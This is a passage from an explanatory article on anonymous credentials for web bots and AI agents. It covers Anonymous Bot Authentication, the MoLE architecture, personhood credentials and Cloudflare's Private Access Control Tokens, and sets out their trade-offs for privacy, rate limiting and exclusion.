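5. **Rate limit.** Alice presents the credential with each later request until it reaches the limit. Bob does the same with its own credential.

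The proof in the third step includes a number called a nullifier, which depends on the shop's domain name and the period. If Alice tries to get a second credential today, the same number appears and the shop refuses. At another shop the number is different, so the two shops can't use it to recognise Alice.

The system uses separate credentials because general zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing and data. With a limit of 1,000 pages, Alice needs one of these proofs instead of 1,000.

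Suppose the shop issues two credentials today and receives 1,400 page requests that use them. It knows that both bots passed the anchor's checks and that neither can load more than 1,000 pages. It doesn't know that the bots are Alice and Bob, or whether they loaded 700 pages each or 1,000 and 400. If one request is for trail shoes and another is for sandals, the shop can't tell from the credentials whether the same bot sent both.

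### What the shop gives up

The shop can no longer block Alice by name, audit what Alice does or link Alice's visits to each other. It can still refuse all bots from one anchor, but that would shut out Bob too. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses because they don't want to make it easy for sites to discriminate against individual bots.

Anonymous credentials make it harder for a shop to act on problems it notices late. The proposed credentials contain a hidden counter, which the shop can raise or lower without seeing its value. If a bot tries stolen passwords, the shop can immediately refuse to renew its credential without learning whose it is, though the bot may be able to get another one in the next period. But if the shop discovers three weeks later that a bot copied its catalogue, it doesn't know which credential to cancel. Anonymous credentials are therefore better suited to browsing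 product pages than to placing orders, for which the shop needs a delivery address anyway.

Anonymous credentials also only partly solve the problem of the Consumer Reports bot that needs to see the prices ordinary shoppers see. The shop couldn't single out that bot, but it might still show all bots one price and people another. The price check would work only if the bot's credential looked the same as a person's.

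### Cheap registration, collusion and the power of anchors

A limit on each bot does little if one operator can register thousands of bots. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) gives a client's total requests as X × E, where X is the number of requests it can make with each endorsement before a site cuts it off, and E is the number of endorsements it has. A scraper with 500 endorsements, each good for 1,000 pages, can take 500,000 pages. If each endorsement requires a $100 registration, the scraper has to pay $50,000, but a hobbyist with one harmless bot also has to pay $100.

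Bots can also collude. If Alice visits only shops and Bob visits only news sites, each can lend the other the allowances it doesn't use. Each then gets double the limit, and no site can detect the sharing from the credentials.

An anchor and a shop might collude to identify a bot. The zero-knowledge proof is meant to keep Alice anonymous even if they share all their records. But a dishonest anchor could endorse each bot under a different key, so that a proof about one key would identify one bot. Public records of which keys an anchor uses could expose this. Anonymity also depends on the size of the group, and is weak if the anchor has only two customers.

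Anchors decide who can get a credential, so a bot that an anchor rejects may lose access to every site that relies on that anchor. Rescorla and Barnes say sites could choose among independent anchors with published policies, but they also want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. EFF's worry about approved lists would then apply to the anchors' lists instead of the sites'. Anyone who stole an anchor's key could also create unlimited endorsements.

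### Personhood credentials

Some sites care less about how many bots visit than about how many people are behind them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. It has two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential. For example, a state could offer one to everybody with a tax number.
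- The holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

The proposal assumes that AI systems can't pass as people in person and can't break state-of-the-art cryptography. The second assumption holds only as long as the particular algorithms used remain unbroken.

A customer could let a shopping agent present their credential. The shop would learn that a person is behind the request, but not that the person is at the keyboard or has approved the order. If the customer ran 100 agents, they would all have the same pseudonym at the shop and could share one allowance. The shop could also ban this customer or link their visits, which it couldn't do with Alice, but it couldn't track them across shops.

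A ban would be hard to escape, which is useful against fraudsters but harsh on an honest customer whose agent has been hijacked. People could also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that none has too much power and people can choose what kind of proof to give. But if a shop accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts.

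### Private Access Control Tokens

Browser makers are now working on a related system for people and agents. At a workshop in London in May 2026, hosted by Cloudflare, participants made it their first priority to reduce the number of checks users face, according to Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer. They counted AI agents in browsers as part of this problem. On 22 June, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

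PACT would let any site that knows a user act as an anchor. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* gives the example of a VPN service that vouches for its subscribers. Many sites now block VPN users because abusive and honest visitors share network addresses. With PACT, a site could limit each subscriber separately without learning who they are.

An agent could carry its user's credential, and a site couldn't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent was browsing. If the agent misbehaved, the user's credential would lose access. Alternatively, the agent's operator could run its own anchor and vouch for its agents.

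PACT also hides which anchor vouched for a visitor, because the anchor could reveal which sites the visitor uses. In the basic version of Anonymous Bot Authentication, a shop does learn the anchor. Hiding it forces the shop to give every newcomer the same access. If the shop accepts both a bank and a free forum as anchors, the bank's customers start with whatever limit the shop considers safe for the forum's users, though they can earn more access through good behaviour. Accepting more anchors makes the system more open but weakens the limits on newcomers, which is broadly consistent with Cloudflare's three-way trade-off.

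The shop also can't easily tell which anchor is vouching for abusive visitors. Mozilla suggests encrypted reports that show the total abuse linked to each anchor without identifying anyone. The July 2026 draft by Schlesinger and colleagues has only a placeholder for its section on this feedback.

Mozilla argues that visitors with no relationship to an anchor would be no worse off than today, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which gives sites a reason to drop that option. rud.is (2026), a critical blog post, lists archives, security researchers, Tor users and RSS readers (programs that collect news feeds) among the honest visitors without a relationship to an issuer. It also predicts that abusers will farm tokens and that sites will respond by demanding proof of approved hardware.

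*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was not yet in use on 31 July. Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published two drafts on 6 July, one on the MoLE architecture and one on its protocols. Both were individual proposals with no formal standing at the IETF, and they expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, but the list is not a working group. Anonymous Bot Authentication, which builds on MoLE, is also at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not had significant security analysis.

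### From proving a property to demanding it

Cloudflare acknowledges that its planned system for proving properties of visitors could come to be used to require those properties. A token that now shows that a visitor solved a CAPTCHA could later show that they own an approved phone or have a Google account, and anyone without the required phone or account would be shut out.

This has partly happened. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use Privacy Pass but depend on a check of the user's Apple device. Google's Web Environment Integrity, a proposal abandoned in 2023, would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device.

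Cloudflare replies that "Gates already exist". Sites already demand logins and block shared network addresses, and an anonymous proof would reveal less than a login does. This is a good reply for sites that already have gates, but it doesn't show that other sites will stay open. Suppose the shop doesn't require a login because that would drive away 30% of its visitors. If browsers can send a token automatically and only 3% of visitors lack one, the shop may start requiring the token, and those 3% would lose access they have today.

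Cloudflare also proposes a test: anyone in the world should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. If only proofs from particular manufacturers are accepted, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". The test is sensible, but each site would choose its own anchors, and nobody has the authority to make every site stop.

### Silence when honest parties need not give a name

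An honest agent may leave its requests unsigned to protect privacy. If agents could prove good standing anonymously, this reason would be weaker, and a request without any credential would be stronger evidence of hostility.

In the earlier example with 5,000 hostile senders among 100,000, a silent sender had a 63% chance of being hostile if 3% of honest senders also stayed silent. Suppose anonymous credentials persuade two thirds of the silent honest senders to signal. Then 950 honest senders and 4,950 hostile ones remain silent, and the chance that a silent sender is hostile rises to 84%.

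The shop's threshold for refusing a public page was 80%, so it would turn away silent senders that it used to serve. Anonymous credentials would help the 1,900 honest senders who start using them and harm the 950 who don't. The 950 might include an archive that no anchor accepts, or a price tester that has to look like an ordinary shopper.

These figures assume that hostile senders rarely get credentials. If lax anchors approved 60% of them, only 2,000 would remain silent, and a silent sender would have a 68% chance of being hostile. The shop would keep serving the silent senders, but it would also admit 3,000 hostile senders with valid credentials.

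PACT could change what a missing credential implies about people even more than about agents. If Chrome, Edge and Firefox all presented credentials automatically, most people would have one to show. Someone with an old or unusual browser would then be harder to distinguish from a scraper, so the shop would need to keep another way in, such as a login or a lower limit on how fast a visitor can load pages.
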